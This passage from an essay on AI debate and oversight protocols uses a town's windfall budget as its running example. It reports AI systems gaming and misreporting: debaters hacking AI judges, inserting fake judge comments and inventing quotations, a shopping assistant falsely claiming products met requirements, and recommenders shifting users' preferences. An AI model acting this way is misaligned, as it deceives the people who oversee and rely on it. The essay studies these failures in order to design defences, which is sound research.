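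Each debater could also have to state the other side's case in terms that its supporters accept. Before arguing for A, the debater would write a short case for B and revise it until a few residents who favour B agreed that it represented their view. This makes it harder to win by attacking a weak version of the opposing view, and every judge hears the rival framing from both sides. The rule also takes time, and it gives the approving residents power, because they could refuse any summary that didn't flatter them. It protects A better than B in one respect, because families in debt can say whether a summary represents them, while someone alive today has to approve the case on behalf of the residents of 2075.

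### After the exchange

A protocol can make the reframing test a rule by accepting a verdict only if the judge reaches it under both framings, so that no debater wins through one framing alone. In the weight model, a judge facing the close windfall question picks A 77 per cent of the time under the frame for A, and 6 per cent of the time under an equally strong frame for B. If the two verdicts are otherwise independent, the judge picks A both times in 4 per cent of cases and B both times in 22 per cent. In the other 74 per cent, the verdicts conflict and the protocol returns no answer. On the clear question, where present need deserves a weight of 0.8, the judge almost always picks A both times.

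The rule mostly blocks verdicts on close questions, where the framing could have decided the outcome. Real judges may repeat their first verdict just to look consistent, which would make the test too easy to pass. UK AISI suggests using human participants to study how much small changes in the input alter a protocol's results, and knew of no earlier work on that question.

Delaying the verdict prevents an AI from swaying it through passing emotion or false urgency. It is unclear how long the delay should be. In Teng and colleagues' small study, the chatbot's effect on moral ratings hadn't faded after two weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy conversations, most of the AI's effect had gone after five to ten months, but few councils can wait that long to set a budget. UK AISI also leaves open whether more time for reflection helps when people train an AI, because slower judges produce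 fewer verdicts. It cites research suggesting that people should make both very easy and very hard choices quickly, presumably because extra thought changes little. If so, delay is most useful when judges still have something to learn or a strong feeling to get over.

Finally, judges should be able to call a question too close to decide. When they must pick A or B, a slight preference counts as a full win, and a small push can reverse it. Suppose judges in the weight model call the question too close whenever the score is within 0.5 of zero. The considered score is −0.16, so a debater for A would have to move more than 0.08 of the weight to win, instead of 0.02. A small push could still change the outcome when the score is near 0.5 or −0.5, but only between a verdict and no verdict, not from one option to the other.

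The judges in Michael and colleagues' study gave each answer a probability, which let them express doubt. A value question may have no true answer to assign a probability to, but a councillor could estimate the chance that they would still favour option A after a month of hearing both sides.

In the town, a verdict of "too close" favours B, because the money stays in the bank if the council can't decide, and that is nearly what B recommends. The debater for B would then be happy with a stalemate and could aim for confusion. The council therefore has to choose in advance a default that favours neither side, such as splitting the money.

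### Checklists and training for judges

A checklist makes judges look for particular faults before they vote. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge of mathematics problems was told to ignore persuasive language and to mark a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. Ignoring persuasive language is harder than checking for a proof, because the judge must first notice what is persuading it.

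In the windfall example, a judge with a checklist could check whether each debater's case mentions both the indebted households and the employer, and whether the judge would accept the same argument if it supported the other option. But a checklist also draws the judge's attention to the items on it. One that names the employer but omits the children of evicted families tilts the judge towards B. Debaters who know the list will also tailor their arguments to it.

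Judges could also use an AI that points out problems in each case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which criticism written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. In a dispute over emphasis, a judge would struggle to tell an invented problem from a real one.

Training and experience may help judges less than one would hope. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists controlled experiments in which jurors and professional judges were susceptible to framing and anchoring. Training on factual questions can show judges their mistakes. On value questions, trainers could instead show judges two equivalent descriptions of the same case some days apart and tell them when their verdicts conflict. This teaches judges to be consistent, but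 it doesn't correct a bias that affects both verdicts, such as being too impressed by stories about families.

An AI trained on these judges' verdicts would also learn which of the judges' weaknesses their training had missed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems that do research are optimised, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Checklists and training courses should therefore change from time to time, and testers should look for new tricks as well as old ones.

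### What a jury can correct

Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. The same review reports extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases that courts had assigned at random, so the result could depend heavily on which judge heard the case.

The usual argument for juries is a calculation. Say that a judge is right when their vote matches the option that most residents would favour on considered judgement, and that each judge is right 60 per cent of the time. If three judges make independent errors, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. For any odd number of judges n, each right with probability p, the formula is

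P(majority right) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of n. Seven judges reach 71.0 per cent.

The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If a frame affects all of them so strongly that they always vote the same way, seven judges are no better than one. If a frame leaves their other errors independent but makes each judge right less than half the time, adding judges makes the result worse.

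| Situation | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| All judges always vote the same way | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A frame lowers each judge to 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A frame lowers each judge to 45% | 45% | 43% | 39% |

A jury can also increase what a debater gains from slanting. In the weight model, the unanswered frame for A raises A's chance of winning from 31 to 77 per cent with one judge. With seven such judges, it raises A's chance from 14 to 95 per cent, because the majority vote removes the random errors that sometimes saved B. If the frame worked on only three of the seven, A would win about 51 per cent of the time. Diversity therefore helps when judges react differently to the same frame. People of different ages and incomes may do so, but a designer could check by trying both framings of an unrelated question on the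 candidates. Choosing judges this way gives whoever selects the jury a good deal of power, since people's reactions to frames are probably linked to their values.

Different AI models may provide less diversity than their names suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers' families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli estimated the panel's number of effectively independent votes as

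n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, when independent errors would have given about 94 per cent, and the best single model was just as accurate. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall.

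Kohli's measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for the human annotators across three sets of questions, so people's errors overlapped less, which is a good reason to put people on the windfall jury. They should vote privately before any discussion, and nobody should require them to agree. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of one AI model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time when the panel could disagree and 54 per cent of the time when it had to reach consensus.

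### Judge hacking in theory

In debates that narrow to a single small claim, the debaters largely choose which claim the judge assesses in the end. A judge who is right about almost everything can still be unsafe if a debater can steer the discussion towards the few claims the judge gets wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They urgently call for solutions and argue on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce the problem.

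They predict, however, that voting won't remove errors that most of a jury shares. They leave open how to weigh jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should talk to each other, and how to combine people with AI jurors. They think it crucial to test how judges do on the worst claims a debater could reach, because an average over ordinary claims can hide poor judgment on those. For the windfall, the worst claim might be a comparison that almost everyone accepts without thinking, such as the claim that a town, like a family, should never spend its savings.

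Models have already learned to hack their judges during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, summarising *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that a model trained by reinforcement learning against an AI judge ends up fooling the judge into giving high rewards, and that adding an opponent reduces this. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. In mathematics, an opponent can point to errors, so an opponent may protect the judge less on value questions where both sides say only true things.

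A designer can deliberately look for the worst case. *Can we trust the judge* describes a suggestion by Buhl and colleagues (2025) to train one debater while keeping the other fixed, which pushes the first to find flaws that a human judge might miss. Before relying on its protocol, a town could have testers train a debater to argue for A against a fixed opponent and measure how often it won on questions where residents clearly favoured the other option.

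### Redesigning the protocol around human error

The alternative to correcting people with checklists and training is to design a protocol that still works when they make mistakes. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the conditions under which debate would train an AI towards the right goal. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, includes biased, context-sensitive judgement and contested values among five bottlenecks in human supervision, so we can't assume that condition holds.

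In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposed a way to weaken the condition. He starts with a protocol that would be safe if people answered every basic question correctly. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, he can replace people's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when she has an argument that holds despite errors on that share of questions.

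Suppose Alice defends B, and her whole case depends on people agreeing that a benefit to someone not yet born counts as much as one to someone alive. Bob marks that question, reverses the answer and wins. To win, Alice would need enough arguments for B, each relying on different answers, that Bob couldn't mark a question in every one. The council could then hold a second debate with Alice defending A. If she lost both, neither option would have a robust case, and the council could treat the choice between A and B as too close to call.

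The proposal's main difficulty is that ε, the share of questions people get wrong, depends on which questions the designer counts. If people are wrong about only 100 of 10,000 questions of the kind they ordinarily answer, ε is 1 per cent. Debaters trained to win might ask mostly those 100, and people would then be wrong nearly every time. The designer could instead measure ε among the questions that trained debaters ask. Those questions are easy to observe, but the designer would still have to assume that people are wrong about only a few of them.

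A reader of the post raised the opposite worry, that all the questions relevant to one topic may be such a small part of the whole collection that Bob could mark every one of them. Nearly every question about this town's windfall would fit within 1 per cent of ordinary questions, so Alice could never win, even when one option was clearly better.

Bob's rule would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the question is known. Cliff decides whether to reject each answer and is reset every time, so he can't adjust his replies as the debate goes on. Testers give him sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. The weakness is that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance.

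Someone also has to choose ε. In the discussion under the UK AISI post, another reader asked how experiments could reveal people's error rate when there are no right answers to compare them with. One reply was that larger, more expert teams with more time can sometimes give better answers, which provides a partial check. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little, though the person who suggested this said it was not "amazing".

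For value questions, the verdict of a long and careful process could serve as the right answer, and quick verdicts that differ from it would count as errors. But the proposal is designed for rare errors. If the word "inheritance" affects most judgements about public money, errors are common, and an ε large enough to cover them would leave Alice without a winning argument on almost any question.

### Structured ways to collect values

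Some methods collect what people care about instead of asking them for a verdict on A or B. A moral graph records the values people describe and which of those values they consider wiser in a particular situation. The Habermas Machine (Tessler et al., 2024) uses a language model to draft statements that people with different opinions might all endorse, then revises the drafts based on their criticism.

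Both methods could help the town. A moral graph might show that many supporters of both A and B worry about families who would struggle if they suddenly lost work, and disagree mainly about when to help them. A common statement might lead to a compromise, such as paying off the worst debts now and investing the rest.

But somebody still controls the framing. In a footnote, Edelman and colleagues argue that any method of eliciting preferences contains a view about what is worth caring about, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons and time for only a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about specific conflicts, such as truth against kindness, and needs an idea of what integrity is to choose the right ones. An AI interviewing residents about the windfall would likewise have to decide whether to ask about hunger, thrift or grandchildren.

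The model that writes the summaries also has influence. A resident who says "we shouldn't leave people behind" might approve a card reading "support for those in need", even though they were thinking of their grandchildren. A common statement might win approval because it is vague ("care for people today while protecting the town's future"), which would leave the decision to whoever interprets it. And if a developer rewards the model for statements that people approve, the model has the same incentive to influence people as an adviser does.

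As a precaution, residents could write their own considerations before the interview, see every question the AI asked their neighbours, and attach a dissent to the common statement. The town could also run two interviewers with differently worded instructions and compare the values each one found. Edelman and colleagues favour structured models of value but say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

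### One protocol for the windfall

A town with several weeks and a few dozen willing residents could combine these rules as follows.

1. The council publishes the options, including a split of the money, and the default that applies if no option wins.
2. Residents who favour A and residents who favour B write the question together, and agree how to describe the money.
3. Two AI debaters argue about the forecasts under methods the council has chosen. The council records the results in a shared document.
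4. The town draws 40 jurors at random. Each privately writes down the considerations that matter to them, and the debaters never see these lists.
5. Each debater writes a summary of the opposing case and revises it until residents who hold that view accept it.
6. The debaters, both copies of the same model, write three short rounds simultaneously. Each may challenge two descriptions, and neither may add new considerations in the last round. Half of the jurors read the case for A first.
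7. The jurors go back to their lists, note anything the debaters left out, and vote privately for A, B, the split or "too close to call".
8. Two weeks later, the jurors read the same facts under the opposite opening frame and vote again.
9. The council adopts an option only if it wins more than half of the jurors in both votes. Otherwise the default applies.

The protocol is slow, so it suits a decision a town makes once, not the thousands of verdicts an AI's training needs. A developer could use it on a small sample of questions to check faster methods. The town also has to accept that a close question will often end in the default, which makes the choice of default almost as important as the vote.

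The second step is the weakest. Every juror reads the drafting group's question, so a slant in it moves them all in the same direction, and neither enlarging the jury nor reordering the speeches corrects that. The second vote tests only the frames that somebody thought of. If nobody in the drafting group considers that the town might owe something to former residents who built up its reserves, the jurors may never hear this argument unless one of them writes it on a list.

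The town could check this step by having two separately chosen groups draft the question and giving each version to its own jury of 40. A large difference between the juries would mean that the drafting had influenced the result. With juries of that size and evenly divided opinion, the difference would have to be at least about 22 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

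## Training rewards that do not pay for influence

Rules for the exchange limit how an AI can win, but the AI still earns reward by winning, so it benefits from any gap in the rules. A designer can instead change the reward so that the AI gets nothing for influencing the judge. This requires scoring the AI by something its answer can't change, which is hard to find when the question is about values.

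### Scoring an answer as if the judge had not changed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls something delicate if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and suggests a person's political beliefs as a possible example. Few designers would want to list the beliefs that a recommender should encourage in its users, so Farquhar and colleagues try to remove any incentive for the system to influence beliefs, instead of rewarding it for encouraging the right ones.

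Write a for the AI's answer and Z(a) for the judge's state of mind after reading it. An ordinary reward depends on both, as R(a, Z(a)), so the AI can raise it by changing Z. A path-specific objective replaces this with

R(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default answer, such as a plain list of the forecasts. The AI gets credit for everything its answer achieves except what it achieves by changing the judge's state of mind.

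Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long one, because its score assumes that the person is still in the way, so pushing them would gain it nothing. It will still use the short path if the person falls in by accident.

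For the windfall adviser, the delicate part is the judge's salience weights. Suppose the default answer leaves them at 0.48 for present need and 0.52 for the future. If an adviser for A opens with the family about to lose its home, it still moves the real judge's weights to 0.53 and 0.47, but the designer calculates its reward with the default weights. Its expected reward is therefore 0.31, the same as for an even description, and it can raise that reward only by finding a better version of A.

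Carroll and colleagues warned in 2024 that scoring an AI by a person's initial values could lead it to stop the person from changing their mind. Under a path-specific objective, by contrast, the AI gains nothing by changing the weights or keeping them fixed, because the calculation ignores what happens to them.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody can observe how a judge with the old weights would have rated the new answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that when an AI acts over several steps, experiments can't reveal such effects without further assumptions, so designers have to rely on simulations. For a single answer, a developer could ask an editor to reduce it to the proposal and the forecasts, and let judges who have read only that version decide the reward, but the editor would then choose the framing.

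Removing the incentive also makes an AI safe only if the delicate thing is stable, meaning that an AI with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

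Close value questions are probably unstable in this way. In the weight model, an accidental shift of 0.02 turns a close verdict into a toss-up. An adviser that is no longer rewarded for calling the windfall an "inheritance" is not penalized for it either, and may still copy the word from the human writing it learned from.

The objective also gives no reward for good influence. Suppose no councillor has thought about the residents of 2075. An adviser that mentions them will change the weights for a good reason, but it is not rewarded for the change. A designer who uses this method needs another way to make sure the adviser raises considerations the council has missed.

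### Penalising changes in what people want

A less strict approach tolerates some changes in people's preferences but penalises those that go beyond what would probably have happened anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, score each recommendation separately by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed naturally. Nobody can observe the natural preferences, so the researchers estimate how the user's preferences would have changed if the recommender had chosen content at random.

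In a simulation, researchers trained one recommender only for long-term engagement. It scored 7.5 by users' current preferences because it had made them like what it showed them, but it scored about −0.1 by their initial preferences and −1.1 by their natural preferences. Training on the sum of all three scores lowered the current-preference score to 5.3 but raised the other two to 6.2 and 4.6.

A company with real users would have to predict their preferences from past behaviour, using a model that could be wrong. Carroll and colleagues trained and scored recommenders with such a model. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one, which was trained only for engagement, predicting a total score of 7.2 when the true score was 3.4. For the penalised recommender, it predicted 15.2 and the true score was 15.5.

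Applying the same three scores to the windfall shows a gap in the method. Suppose the adviser's reward is how much better its recommended option looks than the other one. Suppose also that the council's initial weights are 0.48 and 0.52, and its natural weights are the same.

| Adviser's answer | Scored by weights after the answer | Sum of all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends A, framed for A | +0.24 | −0.08 |
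| Recommends B, described evenly | +0.16 | +0.48 |
| Recommends B, framed for B | +0.56 | +0.88 |

With the ordinary reward, the adviser earns more by framing the choice in favour of A than by describing B evenly. With the summed reward, framing it in favour of A earns much less, so the adviser no longer gains by reversing the council's leaning. But it still gains 0.40 by framing the choice in favour of B, which makes the council more confident in its existing preference. A designer could remove this gain by leaving out the score based on the weights after the answer, but that would also remove any reward for helping councillors improve their values.

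The result depends on what the designer counts as natural. For a council, the equivalent of random content might be a random selection of letters from residents. But if people in debt write fewer letters than people with savings, that baseline favours B. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless ones. They tested only with simulated users, in a setting they designed so that manipulation would increase the reward.

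### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

An AI can't influence people through an answer they never see. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build a reward on this fact. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle gives its answer, and then a random process occasionally hides that answer from everyone. When this happens, an automatic system waits to see what occurs in the world and scores the answer. When people do see the answer, the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is

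I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if it wasn't, F is what happened, o is the oracle's forecast, and S is a scoring rule. One suitable rule is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle forecasts the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram in which nothing that happens in the world where people read the answer can affect the reward. In the version proposed in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the hidden cases occur only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

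This suits many of the town's factual questions. A developer could ask for forecasts of how many households in different towns will escape debt within a year, hide a few of the answers, and score those at the end of the year. The oracle would have no reason to give a forecast that comes true because people believed it. Waiting twenty years to see whether an employer closes would be much less practical.

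Even so, people's reactions can make an honest answer wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the public forecast was 6. The network's errors fell to zero when people didn't see its forecasts, but not when they did.

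The oracle can't be rewarded in this way for saying that B is better, because no event will show whether it was right. A developer could instead ask it to predict considered judgement, for example what share of a jury would choose A after hearing both sides for two weeks. For perhaps one question in fifty, the developer would hide the prediction and convene a real jury. If the oracle predicted that 45 per cent would choose A and 55 per cent did, its score would be −(0.55 − 0.45)², or −0.01. The oracle couldn't improve its score by using its answer to sway the jurors, because they would never read it.

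Such an oracle would still learn to predict any slant in the jury's process. If the question put to juries always called public savings an "inheritance", the most accurate prediction would include the effect of that word. The council might also follow the predicted majority instead of thinking about the question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. An adviser that could reply only "A", "B" or "too close to call" could not tell a story about a family. However, Krügel and colleagues found that a bare recommendation influenced people about as much as one with an argument. People also read these answers before scoring them, so Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where giving an answer can make it true. "Which option will the council approve of?" is one such question.

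### Feedback after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out, which rewards an AI for raising their hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the person has seen the consequences. Letting real people live with bad advice would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a separate model simulates what the person would do and what would happen next. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't take the adviser's claims as input, so the adviser can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

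Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants to advise customers about products whose features only the assistant could see. Another AI model played the customers and rated the advice. When it rated the advice immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell. One assistant trained on these immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. An assistant trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase truthfully reported that none of the options had 8K resolution.

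They then tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 people with assigned product requirements. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
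| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly distinguished the assistants, but the later ratings clearly did. This is good evidence that delayed feedback discourages false promises.

In the town, a developer could show raters a simulated account of the next thirty years before they rated the adviser. If the adviser for A had exaggerated how many families would stay out of debt, raters would see that fewer did. But an adviser can slant its answer using only true statements, without raising false hopes. A rater who has come to see the fund as money kept from the poor may still see it that way after reading about the closed factory.

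The theory behind the method also assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed and that the AI can mislead them only about what will happen. The developer could partly address this by asking people who had never read the advice to compare the futures under A and B. But their ratings would still depend on whoever chose which lives to describe. A simulation that follows an evicted family and one that follows a worker who loses their job in 2045 could be equally accurate but lead to different ratings.

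Counterfactual oracles and the shopping tests both need an outcome that somebody can check, and the value part of the windfall question has no such outcome. They therefore work poorly for value questions unless the developer accepts the verdict of some careful process as the right answer. Path-specific objectives and preference penalties don't need a right answer, but someone has to decide what the judge's values would have been without the AI.

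### Training through debate

Training through debate doesn't need a baseline or a right answer. It still rewards an AI for persuading the judge, but it also trains an opponent, which makes persuasion harder. Early attempts to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success.

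In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model to solve mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker AI judge voted eight separate times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The team knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

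For comparison, the team trained the same model without Bob, using either the judge's votes or the true answers as the reward. The peak accuracy on problems kept out of training was:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training with the judge alone therefore did 4.7 percentage points worse than training with the true answers. Debate recovered 2.1 of those points, or about 45 per cent of the gap. The estimate comes from three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with the true answers.

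The team considers what happened after the peak more important. Without Bob, accuracy fell as the model learned to fool the judge. It began inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability would be valuable on questions without known answers, where nobody could tell when to stop training.

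Bob also tried to hack the judge. In early experiments, he wrote very long criticisms and won almost every debate, so the team limited him to 50–150 words. He still complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems. When the team weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the weaker judge more reliable, although she also used capital letters and accusations.

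Bob's behaviour matters less than in a live debate because the developer discards his criticisms after training. According to the team's summary of the work, users see only Alice's first answer, so dishonest arguments from Bob are acceptable as long as Alice learns to give good answers. Similarly, the windfall adviser might learn to mention the employer from the start if critics always exposed answers that left out the employer.

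Other results are less encouraging. Wells and colleagues found that accuracy and judge hacking can rise together. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the kind of prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed. The AIs didn't reliably learn the behaviour the theory predicts. Some exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and others settled on strategies that gave no useful information.

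The mathematics results don't carry over directly to questions about values. Debate partly closed a gap in accuracy, but accuracy isn't defined for the windfall question, which has no right answer. Having right answers also let the researchers notice when Bob's long criticisms were making the training fail. With value questions, the judge could become steadily easier to sway while the reward looked normal.

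Bob's better criticisms also pointed to missing steps, which the judge could check, unlike a complaint about emphasis. Even in mathematics, an AI trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, whether for or against Alice, improved only slowly. The team warns that flattering or plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in subjective fields.

In one of the team's failed experiments, the model learned to hack the judge faster when the judge had to pick the better of two solutions than when it saw one solution at a time. The comparison had seemed likely to make hacking harder, because a correct solution might expose a wrong one. The experiment was preliminary, but it gives some reason to doubt that asking judges to choose between two answers, A and B, protects them.

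The team suggests extending the method to tasks without clear answers by using a more powerful AI judge in place of the truth when measuring progress. For value questions, this would work only if the more powerful judge were less affected by framing, and a judge can be better at mathematics without being harder to sway. A safer check would compare the trained adviser's answers with the verdicts of juries that had heard both sides over several weeks. The jurors could also measure the adviser's influence by comparing it with a copy trained without debate.

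### What developers tell their models

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI published several editions of its Model Spec during 2025. Both address manipulation that contains no false statements.

Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This is close to the disclosure test, except that the model only imagines the disclosure. OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. An adviser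 that promoted its own preference by writing nine sentences about the family and one about the employer would break OpenAI's rule even if all ten were true.

On contested questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions to itself. OpenAI asks for an objective point of view that describes the significant positions fairly. Both companies want people to reach their own conclusions, but both let users ask for a one-sided argument, so a councillor could still get a persuasive speech for A. Neither company's guidelines can settle how much attention the family or the residents of 2075 deserve, so a model could follow them sincerely and still slant a close question.

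Written rules don't guarantee that a model will comply. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The Google DeepMind experiment shows how a reward can override an instruction. In most of the debate runs, the team told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirmed correct solutions, but rewarded Bob only when the judge rejected them. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. In another version, the team told Bob to make the strongest case against Alice, and Bob ended up behaving the same way.

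Bob's instruction was only a prompt, but developers can also reward models for following their documents. That should help, but whoever grades the answers becomes another judge for the model to influence. If graders like the phrase "a balanced view", a model may learn to use it in answers that are not balanced.

Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025 and reported good results for their own models. Those tests relied largely on AI graders, which may share the models' blind spots. They also examined the text of the answers rather than their effect on readers, so they can't show how far a model would sway a nearly undecided council. A developer could measure this by comparing the effect of the model's ordinary answers with that of a balanced answer, as in the earlier experiment with two advisers.

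## Which value questions to leave to people

Careful rules and rewards reduce what an AI can gain by slanting an answer, but on a close value question some gain usually remains. A designer can avoid that risk by not asking the AI for a verdict. The list of questions an AI may answer is therefore part of the protocol, and people should set it before the exchange starts. For example, a council gives an AI adviser less room to influence its decision by asking what each option would cost than by asking which option is better.

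### The case for waiting

Some alignment researchers think AI systems can be safe without settling what is good. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) defend this view in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, while discussing how to get a model to report what it knows. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and could swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera without the owner noticing. They want the AI to answer truthfully when the owner asks whether the diamond is still there. They limit themselves to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew the facts, which excludes questions like "Is option A better than option B?"

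They see a good chance that truthful answers to these narrow questions would be enough to make powerful AI safe to use. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can work out later what they want. The AI doesn't need to judge borderline cases of human welfare either, because if it's unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

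The AI still has to act in the meantime, and Christiano and colleagues suggest guiding it through a chain of delegation. A person today can judge the next 24 hours, including whether they will have eaten and be safe, but not the distant future. With the help of the AI's factual answers, they choose whom they would most trust to decide next, either one of their possible future selves or someone else. That person picks a successor in the same way, and this continues for a long time. The AI takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like.

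This resembles idealised reflection, except that each step is short enough for an ordinary person to assess. The AI also doesn't have to predict the last person's views in detail. Its main tasks are to keep people safe and gather resources they can use once they have decided. In the town, it would answer questions about debts and the employer, help keep the budget in order, and let the residents weigh present need against the future, and it would not be rewarded for getting them to choose A.

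The plan works only if keeping people safe is fairly easy, people accept AI systems that mostly wait for them, and the people in the chain are basically reasonable. Small errors could also build up from one step to the next. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk, because the choices they make today affect who they will be tomorrow. This answer is fair for mistakes people would have made anyway, but weaker if AI systems cause new ones.

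An AI might find it easier to make future people satisfied than to do what they want. Christiano and colleagues propose that the people living in a possible future should not be the ones who judge it. Making them easy to please would then not improve the AI's score.

They also accept that their narrow questions would not reveal subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips picks a ten-second advert for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and nothing in those five years looks wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with the versions of them who would have seen other adverts, given that the viewer had no strong preference between the adverts beforehand. If almost every other version would reject the paperclip plan, the AI can discount the one who accepts it, without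 knowing how the advert worked.

A town could reason the same way about briefings. If councillors would choose B after 19 out of 20 equally acceptable briefings and A after one, the one that leads to A is suspect. But if they would choose B after 11 and A after 9, no briefing stands out, so the comparison helps least on ambiguous value questions.

The most common outcome can also be the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues imagine a case in which most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, so sane people would be the exception. They would give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. They call this approach their best current guess and are unsure whether an AI could answer the counterfactual questions it requires.

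### Wei Dai's objection

In 2018, Paul Christiano had already separated an AI's aims from its knowledge of what is good. He called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges can still be aligned in this sense if it made an honest mistake. An aligned AI might also fail to work out what is right, as a well-meaning human assistant might, but Christiano treated that as a separate problem. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked this definition because it separated an AI's motivation from its competence and treated the most urgent problem as one of motivation.

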